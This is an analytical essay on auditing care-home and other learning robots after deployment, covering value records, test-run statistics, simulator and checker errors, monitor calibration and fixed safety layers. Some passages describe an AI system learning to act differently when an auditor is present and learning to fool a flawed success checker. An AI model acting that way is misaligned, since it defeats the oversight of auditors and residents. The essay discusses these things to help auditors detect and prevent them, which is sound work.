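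A dated value record is direct evidence of the designers' intentions, though a maker could write one for show. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) warn in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* of "ethical white-washing", in which worthy goals lend legitimacy to systems that breach basic ethical principles. An auditor can check for this by asking which design decisions changed because of the record. If none did, the maker may have written it afterwards.

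The record is only partial evidence of embodied values. Its tests show what the March policy did at a hundred doors, which is only part of proper use. The record is not evidence of realised values, because the designers wrote it before anyone had used the robot.

A robot that does not learn after deployment usually continues to embody the same values as long as people use it as intended in similar surroundings, but a learning robot may not. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel argues that self-learning systems are harder to control than traditional ones and more prone to unintended consequences. Umbrello and van de Poel say that such a system can "disembody" a value its designers built in, meaning that it adapts in a way that no longer serves that value.

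In one imaginary example, a tax office uses a neural network to select tax returns for inspection. The designers want to avoid bias, so they leave out ethnicity, as well as postcodes, from which the network could infer it. The network may still learn to single out a group unfairly, either from its training data or from its own results, and the bias may be impossible to see by inspecting the network.

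### A round that meets every requirement

The care-home robot can lose a value in a similar way. In March it delivered towels and bed linen at ten o'clock, when most residents were dressed and their doors were closed. It waited an average of 40 seconds at each door. The robot also learns better times for its rounds, and when it tries seven o'clock, the average wait is 8 seconds. This saves 16 minutes over 30 rooms. If the training reward subtracts 1 point for every second, the seven o'clock round scores 960 points more.

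The waits are short because carers who are washing and dressing residents leave the doors open as they go in and out, and are there to take the linen. The robot does not detect personal care directly, but an open door with someone nearby is a good sign of it, much as a postcode can be a sign of ethnicity.

| Measure (invented figures) | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Closed doors at which the robot waited | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
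| Open doors at which it behaved as required | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Average wait at a door | 40 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Deliveries during washing or dressing, per round | 1 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

The robot meets every requirement in the hierarchy, but on most deliveries it stands in an open doorway and speaks while a carer is washing or dressing someone. This appears only in the last row of the table, and none of the requirements gave a reason to collect those figures.

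The requirements protected dignity in March only because the robot followed the timetable. The designers did not make this a requirement, since the robot they tested already did it. An auditor reading a value record should look for such unstated conditions, for example by asking how a robot could breach each norm while meeting all the requirements below it. For personal care, a carer could probably have answered that question in a few minutes.

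The home could ban deliveries before half past eight, but some residents wash after lunch. A ban on deliveries during personal care would match the norm more closely, but the robot would have to recognise personal care, and pointing a camera through the door to check would itself be an intrusion. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to consider changing the social arrangements around a technology as well as the technology itself. For example, a carer could hang a tag on the door handle to signal that the robot should come back later. The tag is cheap and needs no camera in the room, but it works only if carers remember to use it.

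### Keeping the record open after sale

Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, describe value-sensitive design as a top-down process that starts as early as possible and moves from intended ethical effects to technical specifications. That order suits a product that doesn't change after it is designed. Umbrello and van de Poel propose extending the method over the whole life of systems that learn.

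The process has four phases. Designers analyse the context, identify the values, formulate requirements and build prototypes, which they test on a small scale and then on larger ones. The last phase continues after release. If monitoring shows that the system no longer serves a value, or that it affects one nobody had considered, the designers repeat the phases to redesign it. In the care home, they would trace an observation such as "the robot called while Mrs Hall was in the bath" up the hierarchy to the norm about personal care, and then write a new requirement.

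Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate the process with Corona Datenspende, an app through which Germans could donate health data from smartwatches and phones during the COVID-19 pandemic. They find that technical measures such as pseudonyms and automatic deletion can address some concerns, including privacy. Other concerns depend on how people behave. For example, an app that traces infections might give its users a false sense of security, leading them to keep less distance from others. Umbrello and van de Poel argue that designers can hardly predict such effects without trials with real users.

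The app example is an illustration worked out after the app's release, so it is not evidence that the extended method works. The paper does not follow a system through months of use and then return to its value record to see what has changed. The paper's argument for doing so is convincing, because a value record cannot show which values are realised, and somebody has to look for them in use. It is less clear how practical this would be.

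Suppose the care home reviews the record every three months. Interviewing 12 residents, 6 carers and 4 relatives for 45 minutes each takes 16.5 hours, and watching the robot for two hours on each of three mornings takes another 6. Each review therefore takes 22.5 hours, or 90 hours a year, before anyone analyses the results. A large home might manage this, but a robot that learns every night could change its policy about 90 times between reviews. If it moved its linen round to seven o'clock just after one review, residents would have nearly three months of visits during personal care before the next.

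Reviews would work better with gated updates, because the policy that residents had commented on would stay in service until the next release. With on-site learning, the home would need a trigger for an earlier review. A large change in when or where the robot makes deliveries would be a sensible one, even if the robot still met every requirement, because such a change can undermine the judgement that the requirements are enough.

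The review must also be able to lead to changes in the robot, which the home's manager probably cannot make without the maker. The contract between them would have to specify who runs the review, who may demand a redesign, and which earlier policy the robot uses in the meantime.

### Measuring dignity

In the tax example, Umbrello and van de Poel suggest training the network for fairness as well as for detecting fraud. The care-home equivalent would be to add dignity to the robot's reward, which requires a score for dignity. That score would most likely come from people who watch and rate deliveries, and who may disagree with one another.

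Eide and Holt's rule, which left dignity to human supervision in their hypothetical wheelchair trial, deals with such disagreement. The lower end of the confidence interval for agreement must reach 0.80 for qualities critical to safety or dignity, and 0.70 for others. They measure agreement with weighted kappa, which is the same as ordinary kappa when raters choose between only two answers:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

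where p is the share of cases on which the raters agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance.

Suppose two raters watch 100 deliveries. Each judges 90 of them to be dignified, and they give the same answer on 90. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the deliveries, so κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. This is far below the threshold despite 90% agreement, because most of that agreement could have come from both raters saying "dignified" nearly every time.

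If each rater had judged half of the deliveries to be dignified, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. That kappa would still fail the test, because with 100 deliveries the confidence interval extends down to about 0.68. The raters would have to agree on about 95 deliveries to pass. The test is also harder to pass when the robot rarely offends, because the raters then see few clear cases of indignity to agree on. A fair trial would therefore need enough bad deliveries, perhaps staged with actors.

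The rule sensibly stops a maker from certifying dignity using ratings that depend mostly on who gave them. Human supervision is a reasonable alternative for moving someone to or from a wheelchair, because a carer will often be there anyway. It makes less sense for linen rounds, since a person who accompanied the robot to 30 doors could carry the linen themselves. The home could instead have a carer approve any change to the timetable. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not tested their framework on real or simulated operations, so the thresholds remain proposals.

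Raters can agree and still be wrong. Two carers who are used to open doors, for example, may both see nothing wrong with the seven o'clock round. Disagreement can reflect a real difference between people rather than a measurement error, since one resident may mind the robot's visits and her neighbour may not. Eide and Holt cite research in Norwegian care settings that favoured holding repeated workshops and recording dissent, rather than going through a checklist once. A value record that kept the objections of the few residents who minded would be more useful to an auditor than one that reported only the average rating.

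### Choosing between values

Critics have long objected that value-sensitive design has no ethical theory for deciding between conflicting values. Interviews alone can't settle such conflicts, because what people want is not always right. Umbrello and van de Poel accept that some values stakeholders hold may not matter ethically. For example, if most residents preferred an early linen round but three found it humiliating, a count of preferences would favour the early round.

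Friedman and Hendry reply that the method can serve many ethical theories, including the ethics of care, without adopting one. This flexibility leaves the choice of theory to the designers. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) reports that different theories draw attention to different aspects of a technology and argues for using several. A theory that judges actions by their consequences would direct designers to the 16 minutes the staff might gain, while one based on duties would direct them to the wrong of exposing someone without their consent. Using both makes designers less likely to overlook something, but they still have to choose between the two answers.

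Umbrello and van de Poel partially rank values by separating those a design should promote as far as possible from those it must respect. They turn the second group into limits that no design may cross. If efficiency is a value to promote and dignity a value to respect, saving time cannot justify a visit during personal care. This would settle the dispute over the linen round. It would not help if two values that the design must respect conflicted, for instance if a camera used to detect falls also recorded a resident undressing.

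Friedman and Hendry argue in their book that a better design sometimes removes the conflict. For example, a sensor that measured only the height of objects above the floor might detect a fall without recording a recognisable image. When no such design exists, the designers have to choose between the values, and the record should state what they chose and why. If the robot later learns to favour the other value, an auditor can then tell that it has reversed the designers' decision rather than settled a question they had left open.

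### When residents' values change

A value record can also go out of date while the robot stays the same. Friedman and colleagues note that the balance among a person's or a group's values may shift over time. In a care home, the people change too. If a third of the residents leave and new ones arrive within a year, the record will partly describe the wishes of people who no longer live there. An auditor should therefore check who was interviewed, when, and how many of them still live or work in the home.

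Technology can itself change what people value. *Understanding technology-induced value change* (van de Poel, 2022) gives the example of explainability, which people came to treat as a value because machine learning is so opaque. The same could happen in the care home. In March, nobody needed an explanation for the robot's visits because the linen timetable hung on the wall. By June, the robot was arriving at seven and residents wanted to know why. Explanations now matter to them, but the design record doesn't include explainability as a value, so the robot could pass every test in the record without being able to explain a single visit.

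## Which audit assumptions fail when behaviour drifts?

An auditor who relies in June on tests from March assumes that the tests represented the robot and its surroundings well, and that both have stayed the same in certain respects. Learning undermines several of these assumptions, but some are doubtful even for a robot that doesn't learn after deployment.

### The tested policy is the one running

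Suppose the care-home robot's maker ran 3,000 test deliveries with the March policy and recorded no breach of the speed limit. The calculation that gave an upper bound of 0.3% for 1,000 clean passes now gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the chance of a breach per delivery, again with 95% confidence. In general, the bound p after n clean runs solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so it is roughly 3/n when n is large.

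The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and all have the same breach rate. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how an assessor can include doubts about these assumptions in the calculation. If the robot learned during the tests, though, the 3,000 runs would have tested a series of policies, and only the last few would have tested the one that went into service.

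Suppose an update makes the robot choose a different action from the same sensor readings in at most 0.1% of its decisions. A delivery involves 200 decisions and goes exactly as before until the first changed one. If the chance of meeting a changed decision is at most 0.1% at each step, at least 0.999²⁰⁰, or 81.9%, of deliveries contain none. The other deliveries, up to 18.1%, may differ somewhere, and the March tests contain no information about how they end. If they all ended in a breach, the breach rate would be about 18.2%, and the old tests alone can't guarantee a lower one. At 40 deliveries a day, the guaranteed maximum rises from one breach in 25 days to about seven a day.

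This is a worst case, because most changed decisions are probably harmless, such as braking a moment later in an empty corridor. If one in a hundred of the changed deliveries led to a breach, the total would be at most about 0.28%. But nobody can work out that fraction from the March tests, and counting rare breaches in service takes time.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that evaluations of a learning system go out of date because people use a different model from the one that evaluators tested. It suggests requiring such a system to stay within a measurable distance of its tested state. The paper is about language models and reports no experiment, but the arithmetic above supports its argument. By that arithmetic, the limit would have to be about one changed decision in 200,000 per update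 to keep the worst case at 0.2%.

A tighter claim needs new tests or a structural argument. The simplest new test is another 3,000 clean deliveries, but the maker can often run fewer by feeding the new policy the sensor data recorded in the old ones. If the policy always picks the same action from the same readings, and makes every decision in a delivery as before, that delivery also counts as a test of the new policy. In the example, at least 2,456 deliveries would probably still count. The maker would have to repeat the rest, up to 544, in the same situations rather than leave them out, because they are the ones the update affected.

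A structural argument shows that the changed decisions cannot matter. For example, if a separate component caps the robot's speed at 0.5 m/s near people whatever the policy outputs, no policy update can break that limit as long as the component works.

The maker also needs to know which evidence an update affects. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Bate, 2014) proposes giving each item of evidence a version number and a list of its inputs, so that software can find the items a change has made out of date. The report on the 3,000 deliveries would list the March policy, while the measurement of braking distance would list only the brakes, load and floor. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy et al., 2025) considers what an engineer can do with an affected item. Sometimes there is a method for working out whether the old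 result still holds, and sometimes a new check is cheap. For learning robots, there will often be no such method, and a new physical test will be expensive.

### The operating conditions match the tests

The 0.1% bound is an average over the situations in the tests, and the evidence for a rare situation can be much weaker. Suppose only 60 of the 3,000 deliveries went through the day room, all without a breach. Those 60 runs show only that the breach rate there is below about 4.9%. If the robot now takes half its deliveries through the day room, the tests can't rule out an overall rate of 2.4%, even if it drives in each room exactly as it did in March. A robot that no longer learned would have the same problem if the home started serving lunch in the day room, because more deliveries would go there.

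It is hard to guess how much a change in conditions will matter. In *ManiUnit* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, one policy kept about two-thirds of its success rate when testers moved the robot's base, but three others kept only about 22–38%. Among changes that left the base in place, moving the target object lowered success the most. New colours and distracting objects lowered it by at most 11.4 percentage points. An auditor judging by eye might worry about new curtains in the home and overlook a charging dock that someone had moved.

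To restore the assumption, the maker can sort its tests by situation, compare the mix with that of the robot's current rounds, and run more tests for situations that have too few. It may also be able to count the old tests as partial evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle with a clean record from winter, which an assessor wants to use to make a claim about summer. Adverse situations make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse.

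The claim is that the vehicle fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor's confidence in this claim is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer ones would. Further winter evidence adds less and less, because the assessor is still not certain that summer is no worse than winter.

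These figures come from a calculation with chosen inputs, not from a real vehicle. The method also requires a good reason to think the new conditions are no worse, which is hard to find for a day room where many people sit with their feet stretched out. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the vehicle's software fixed and leave updates to future work. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues had already examined how far an old system's record can support a replacement that people believe to be better, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020). For a learned policy, that belief needs evidence because retraining can make performance worse, as the first round did for Physical Intelligence's box-assembling robots.

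### Simulation stands for the real robot

Simulation would be the cheapest way to repeat those 544 deliveries, and many makers will want to use it to test every update. The result depends on the physics engine, which calculates how objects move and collide, and on the success checker, a short program that determines whether the robot did the task. Two audits in 2026 found errors in both.

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines contact errors in five benchmarks. In one case, a simulated robot put a can in a basket and let go. The physics engine wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall. It corrected the overlap in a single step by throwing the can out at 22 m/s, and the benchmark recorded a failure by the policy.

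On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained a simulator error. On the benchmark's other 45 tasks, 12 of 146 failures did. The simulator did not cause every failure. When the researchers replayed the same actions with a gentler correction, 21 of the 40 failures passed, but 10 of the 19 successes that contained an error failed. After they repaired the engine, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 before.

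The effect was smaller across whole benchmarks. Removing the affected episodes raised that policy's success rate over all 50 tasks from 90.8% to 93.0%. On the other four benchmarks, most success rates changed by a percentage point or less, although one rose from 40.0% to 48.5% in a sample of 40 episodes. The software that looks for these errors also needs human help, because on two of the benchmarks, fewer than a third of the episodes it flagged contained a real error.

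Such errors are dangerous for an audit of a changing robot because they are concentrated in a few tasks. A maker could compare its simulator with the real robot on dozens of tasks and find good agreement, but the simulator could still be wrong as soon as the robot learned to put things in baskets.

Success checkers have a similar weakness. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, used a language model to look for situations in which a checker's verdict would contradict the written task, built those situations in simulation and reviewed the pictures. They found 61 defects in 49 of 142 tasks. Forty of the defects led the checker to accept work that the robot had not completed, and 21 led it to reject work that met the instruction. They then repaired the checkers and scored the same episodes again.

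| Benchmark | Wrongly accepted (defects) | Wrongly rejected (defects) | Largest share of one policy's verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 | 5.6% |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 | 6.1% |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 | 9.1% |

The policies ranked the same under the old and repaired checkers on all three benchmarks, so the old checkers were still usable for rough comparisons, but they could be badly wrong on individual tasks. One checker counted a bell as rung when the gripper had only stopped above it. After the repair, one policy's success rate on that task fell from 95% to 20%, another policy lost all its successes, and a third lost none.

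Song and colleagues point out that a scripted expert's demonstration shows only that the checker accepts one way of doing a task, while a learned policy may stop early or finish differently. A policy that keeps learning has more chances to reach a situation where nobody has tested the checker. If the maker also uses the checker's results for training, the robot could learn to stop above the bell without its test score falling.

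Makers can limit these errors by testing checkers on half-finished work and unusual but valid solutions, and by recording every physics step so that someone can investigate odd results. They should also test each important update on real hardware as well as in simulation. Zhou and colleagues' repaired engine gave the same ranking of five policies as tests on a real robot, whereas the original engine put a different policy first.

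Some newer simulators are neural networks, and updating one to keep up with a changing robot can make it worse for training policies, even if its predictions improve. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied a published model of the four-legged ANYmal D, in which engineers train walking policies. He trained copies of it further on data from a conventional physics simulation. All 18 copies he tested predicted the robot's movements better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but the policies trained inside 13 of them failed to walk properly. At the original learning rate, 20 steps of further training on the model were enough to cause this failure.

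Running a proven walking policy inside each copy was a better guide to which copies still worked than the prediction error eight steps ahead. Singh did all of this on a laptop, with one gait on flat ground and no physical robot. A maker who retrains a simulator on service data should still check that a trusted policy behaves normally inside it.

### Monitors stay calibrated

A monitor is calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches how often it is wrong. Singh also examined the ANYmal simulator's uncertainty estimate, which is based on how much five versions of a prediction differ. If the estimate were calibrated, about 68% of outcomes would fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. After 100 steps, or two seconds of walking, only 4.6% did. The estimate ranked predictions well from more to less reliable (its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90), but it greatly understated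 the errors.

The fault also grew as predictions reached further ahead. To cover 68% of outcomes, Singh had to multiply the estimate by 6.6 for predictions one step ahead and by 31 for those 100 steps ahead. A maker who checked calibration only one step ahead would have missed most of the problem. Using a separate multiplier for each number of steps brought coverage back to about 68%, but large errors were still more common than the corrected estimate implied.

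Singh then tested whether any signal could raise an alarm during a run when the simulator's prediction had become worse than simply assuming that nothing would move. None worked reliably:

- An alarm based on whether the predicted movements were physically consistent scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 95% interval ran from 0.40 to 0.68.
- An alarm based on how quickly small errors grow scored 0.50, while simply counting the steps since the start scored 0.64.
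- Correcting the simulator whenever the first alarm went off left 10.1% more error than making the same number of corrections on a fixed schedule.

These alarms monitored a simulator's predictions rather than a robot among people, so their results don't show that monitors in service are useless. They do give an auditor a reason to ask for evidence that an alarm works better than a fixed schedule of checks before agreeing to replace the schedule.

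Singh's simulator was badly calibrated before anyone changed it. Even a well-calibrated monitor can go wrong after an update, and conformal prediction, a common way to set safety margins, shows why. Suppose the care-home robot predicts where residents will walk, and the maker measures the prediction error on 99 trips. The maker uses the 95th smallest error, say 0.30 m, as the margin. If the next trip is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 95% chance that the margin covers it. The method needs no other assumption about how people move.

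"Like the others" means that the trips must be exchangeable, so reordering the 100 trips would not change the probabilities. This fails after a policy update, because the 99 old trips used one policy and the next trip uses another. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian, who crosses differently in front of a slow car than in front of one speeding up. Measuring the errors again solves only part of the problem, because the new margin changes how the robot drives, which changes how people move and therefore changes the errors again.

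The proposed remedy is to widen the margin by the most that the update could change people's movements. Suppose a change of 0.1 m/s in the robot's speed can shift a resident's path by at most 0.2 m. An update that alters speeds by up to 0.05 m/s then adds 0.10 m, widening the margin from 0.30 m to 0.40 m. The method works in two case studies, one with a car and a pedestrian and one with a quadcopter, but it requires a known limit on how strongly people react. Nobody knows that limit for residents who startle easily, and a very cautious guess could leave the robot unable to pass anyone in a corridor.

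*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), a paper on software agents, describes the standard remedy as recalibrating on fresh data from the updated system. This works for gated updates, but a robot that makes 40 trips a day and learns every night would never complete 99 trips with the same policy.

Other methods adjust the margin as the robot works. The planner in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) tests whether recent errors still look exchangeable with the old ones. If they don't, it abandons the old calibration and from then on widens the margin after each miss and narrows it after each success. This guarantees only the long-run average, a limit that *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also notes in another adaptive method.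 A 95% average over a year of 14,600 trips allows 730 misses. Because the margin widens after each miss, they are unlikely to all fall in the three weeks after a bad update, but the guarantee doesn't rule this out.

Even on a frozen robot, a fixed sensor tolerance can go out of date if a lens gets scratched or the lighting changes.

### One robot stands for the fleet

Makers usually test a few robots and sell many. In *SPACE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 50 demonstrations of a robot arm lifting a box from the floor onto a desk. The policy succeeded in 98% of 50 attempts on the arm used for the demonstrations, but in 18% on a second arm of the same model.

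The policy had learned commands that suited the first arm. When the researchers replayed a recorded movement on both arms, the first ended up 6.3 mm off on average and the second 32.6 mm off. They attribute the difference to wear, manufacturing variation and set-up details such as cable tension. In their alternative, the policy outputs a target movement, and a small adapter converts this into commands for the particular arm. This raised success on the second arm to 84%. The adapter takes less than a minute to set up but keeps adjusting while the arm works, so an auditor would need a record of its settings too.

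The comparison covers two arms and one task, and other policies may transfer better. *Learning from Fleet Experience* took the sensible precaution of testing on two robots that had supplied no training data, with 60 trials per robot on each task. But if one robot in ten had a fault, a sample of two would miss it 81% of the time, however many runs each robot did. By the same calculation as for clean runs, a maker would have to test 29 robots without finding a fault to be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten has it.

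The test location also matters. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) ran each task at only one workstation, so it does not show whether the results would be the same at another. At one station, the front camera was misaligned for every policy but one.

Robots with frozen policies differ only in hardware and surroundings. If they learn on site, their policies diverge too, so the maker would have to sample the fleet again from time to time. It should choose robots with different histories, such as one from a home with a busy day room and another from a home where most residents stay in bed.

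### The written requirements capture their purpose

A care-home robot that never left its charging bay would keep both the speed limit and the bedroom rule. Something similar happened in Singh's tests. He first scored policies with the reward from the published training code. Two simulators that he had damaged by shrinking them produced policies that stood still, and because these policies never fell, their simulators ranked third and fourth out of nine. Singh then added a score for following the commanded speed and direction, on which standing still scored 0.069 and the published walking policy scored 0.942.

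A requirement can also miss how a robot does a task. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) reports tests that disturbed the inputs to two robot policies and measured their movements as well as their success. In one set of ten tasks, the disturbances made one policy significantly slower in all ten and jerkier in seven, and the other slower in seven and jerkier in five. Success rates did not always reflect these differences. A resident taking a cup from a robot would notice the jerkiness, even if the delivery counted as a success.

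Drift makes this worse because the tested policy may have served a requirement's purpose in a way that nobody wrote down. The ten o'clock linen round, for example, protected residents' dignity because it avoided the time when they were being washed. An auditor should therefore also track a few things that no rule mentions, such as how often residents step aside, and recheck whether the requirement's purpose is still met when one of them changes a lot. A robot whose policy is frozen needs these checks too, since the home might move washing to ten o'clock.

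### Behaviour under test matches ordinary service

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that a learning system could learn to recognise when someone is evaluating it and behave more cautiously then. It could do this without intending to deceive, because it might just learn that certain situations call for different behaviour. The piece presents this as a scenario for software and cites no case of it.

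Suppose an auditor visits the care-home robot every month in a yellow jacket and marks each fast pass as a failure. On other days nobody checks its speed, so fast passes count as successes. If all these deliveries go into training, the policy that earns the most reward is slow when a yellow jacket is in view and fast otherwise. A frozen robot might have picked up a similar habit during factory training, but it can't learn one from the audits.

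The simplest protection is to keep audited deliveries out of the training data. The auditor can also compare speeds near residents on audit days with those on other days, or ask the maker to feed the policy the same recorded scene with and without the jacket. Comparing days can mislead, because people may also behave differently during an audit. If carers close more doors when an auditor is in the building, even a robot whose policy is frozen will seem to behave better that day.

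In the table, a robot that learns includes one that changes only through the maker's updates.

| Assumption | What relies on it | Which robots it can fail for | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested policy is the one running | Bounds from clean test runs | Only one that learns | New tests, replay of old runs, or a structural argument |
| Operating conditions match the tests | Average breach rates | Any deployed robot | More tests in the situations the robot now meets |
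| Simulation stands for the real robot | Cheap tests of updates | Any deployed robot | Repaired engines and checkers, and paired trials on hardware |
| Monitors stay calibrated | Alarms and safety margins | Any deployed robot; every update adds a new chance of failure | Recalibration on fresh data, or a wider margin |
| One robot stands for the fleet | Approval of a whole model range | Any deployed robot; on-site learning widens the differences | Tests on many robots, repeated if they learn |
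| Written requirements capture their purpose | Pass or fail verdicts | Any deployed robot | Measures outside the requirements, and a review when they change |
| Behaviour under test matches ordinary service | Audit visits and scheduled tests | Only one that learns can pick up new test-day habits | Audit runs kept out of training, and comparison with service logs |

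## Can a fixed safety layer make up for a changing policy?

A structural argument can keep old evidence valid after an update, so the maker does not have to repeat thousands of deliveries. The maker puts a safety layer between the policy and the motors, a separate component that does not learn and that checks or overrides the policy's actions. If the maker can prove that this layer keeps the robot within a limit whatever the policy does, the proof still holds even if the policy changes every night. This separation argument is the strongest case for relying on design-stage evidence about a robot that keeps learning. A fixed layer may also mean that the maker does not need a notified body under the Machinery Regulation.

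### A limiter for the speed rule

Suppose the care-home robot has a speed limiter that brakes when necessary, based on a certified sensor's measurement of the distance to the nearest person. An outside laboratory has confirmed the sensor's maximum error. The robot cruises at 0.8 m/s and must slow to 0.5 m/s before anyone is within 1 m. The limiter therefore has to start braking when the person is still more than 1 m away, with enough margin for everything that can happen before the robot has slowed down.

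| What the distance has to cover (invented figures) | Metres |
|---|---|
| The zone where the limit applies | 1.00 |
| The robot's travel during a reaction time of 0.1 s | 0.08 |
| The robot's travel while it slows at 0.5 m/s², which takes 0.6 s | 0.39 |
| A person walking towards it at 1.2 m/s for those 0.7 s | 0.84 |
| Sensor error | 0.05 |
| Total | 2.36 |

If the limiter starts to brake whenever the sensor reads 2.36 m, the robot obeys the rule no matter what speed the policy requests. The evidence for this covers the sensor, the brakes, the floor, the load and the fastest walker, but not the policy, so it all remains valid after the May update. The old test deliveries could guarantee only that there would be at most seven breaches a day, and that worst case no longer applies.

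Doorways are an exception. If a resident steps out 0.8 m in front of a robot travelling at 0.8 m/s, the robot breaks the rule before it can brake. The maker could cap the speed at 0.5 m/s everywhere, which needs no distance sensor, but the robot would then take 120 seconds instead of 75 to travel a 60 m corridor.

### Simplex

Engineers used fixed safety layers before robots ran on large neural networks. In the Simplex architecture, a simple, verified controller stands by to take over from an unverified one that performs better. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, credits the pattern to Sha in 2001 and mentions later uses in aircraft and spacecraft. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers and updating them while a system was running. It therefore suits a robot whose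 policy changes in service.

Before the robot enters service, engineers work out a region of positions and speeds from which the simple controller can always keep the robot safe. While the robot works, the following steps repeat many times a second:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A decision module calculates where that action could take the robot before the next check.
3. If every possible result is inside the region, the robot carries out the action.
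4. If not, the simple controller takes over. The policy gets control back once the robot is safe and stable again.

A robot that starts inside the region never leaves it, because at each check either the proposed action or the simple controller keeps it there. This is true even if the policy chooses actions at random. The guarantee holds only if the decision module's calculation covers everything that could happen before the next check, the simple controller works from anywhere in the region, and the policy cannot alter or bypass the module or the controller.

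The simple controller also determines how much freedom the policy has. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the policy can use only the region that engineers have certified. If that region is smaller than it could be, the simple controller will take over when there is no danger. Their design for mobile robots chooses among several verified controllers and calculates the region for the current situation. It kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults and when the unverified controller had been trained by imitation. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control steps.

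### Shielding

A shield blocks dangerous actions and lets the policy choose among the rest. Identifying dangerous actions is difficult because an action can be dangerous before it breaks any rule.

Suppose the robot must not reach a bedroom threshold, and it measures its distance from the threshold in floor tiles and its speed in tiles per step. At each step it can change its speed by at most one, and then it moves at the new speed. The robot is safe two tiles away at speed 2, because it can slow to 1, move one tile and then stop. If it is one tile away at speed 2, it is still in the corridor, but it will reach the threshold on the next step even if it brakes. Three tiles away at speed 3 is also unsafe, because the robot can only slow to 2, which leaves it one tile away at speed 2.

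A program can find all such states by working backwards from the forbidden ones until it finds no more. The remaining states are safe. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a safe state as one from which the controller has some way of staying safe whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that lead to safe states. For example, when the robot is four tiles away at speed 2, it may slow down or keep its speed but not speed up.

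*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that either gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or checks the policy's choices and replaces only unsafe actions. Both versions require designers to have a model of how the environment responds to the robot's actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that calculates the shield once, before training. One of its test worlds is a slippery cliff beside lava, where the designer sets a threshold for the risk of ending up in the lava. With a threshold above zero, the shield limits the probability of an accident but does not rule one out.

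Neither method creates new evidence about the robot. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, a layer of this kind uses the results of earlier tests and proofs during operation. If those results were wrong, the layer will apply the same errors to every policy.

### Safety filters around real robot arms

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested a safety layer on a real robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. An obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. Their layer was a filter based on a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the gripper is clear of the obstacle. The filter chooses the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

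ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α sets how fast h may fall. If h is the gap in metres and α(h) = 2h, the gripper may close a 10 cm gap at no more than 20 cm/s and a 1 cm gap at no more than 2 cm/s.

The researchers trained two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on three sets of demonstrations of equal size. Ordinary demonstrations took the direct path, varied ones took several paths with no obstacle, and avoidance ones went around an obstacle. Each figure for completed tasks is out of 20 runs.

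| Model and demonstrations | Filter | Runs with a collision | Sponge tasks completed | Drawer tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ordinary | Off | All | 6 | 9 |
| π0.5, ordinary | On | None | 1 | 1 |
| π0.5, varied | On | None | 13 | 15 |
| π0.5, avoidance | On | None | 15 | 18 |
| GR00T, ordinary | Off | All | 7 | 14 |
| GR00T, ordinary | On | None | 8 | 8 |
| GR00T, varied | On | None | 15 | 14 |
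| GR00T, avoidance | On | None | 15 | 18 |

These results support the separation argument. The same filter worked with every model and training set, and the 240 filtered runs in the table had no collisions. If we treat them as independent tests of the filter, the true collision rate in such scenes is below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. The filter also prevented collisions with obstacles of new sizes, types and positions.

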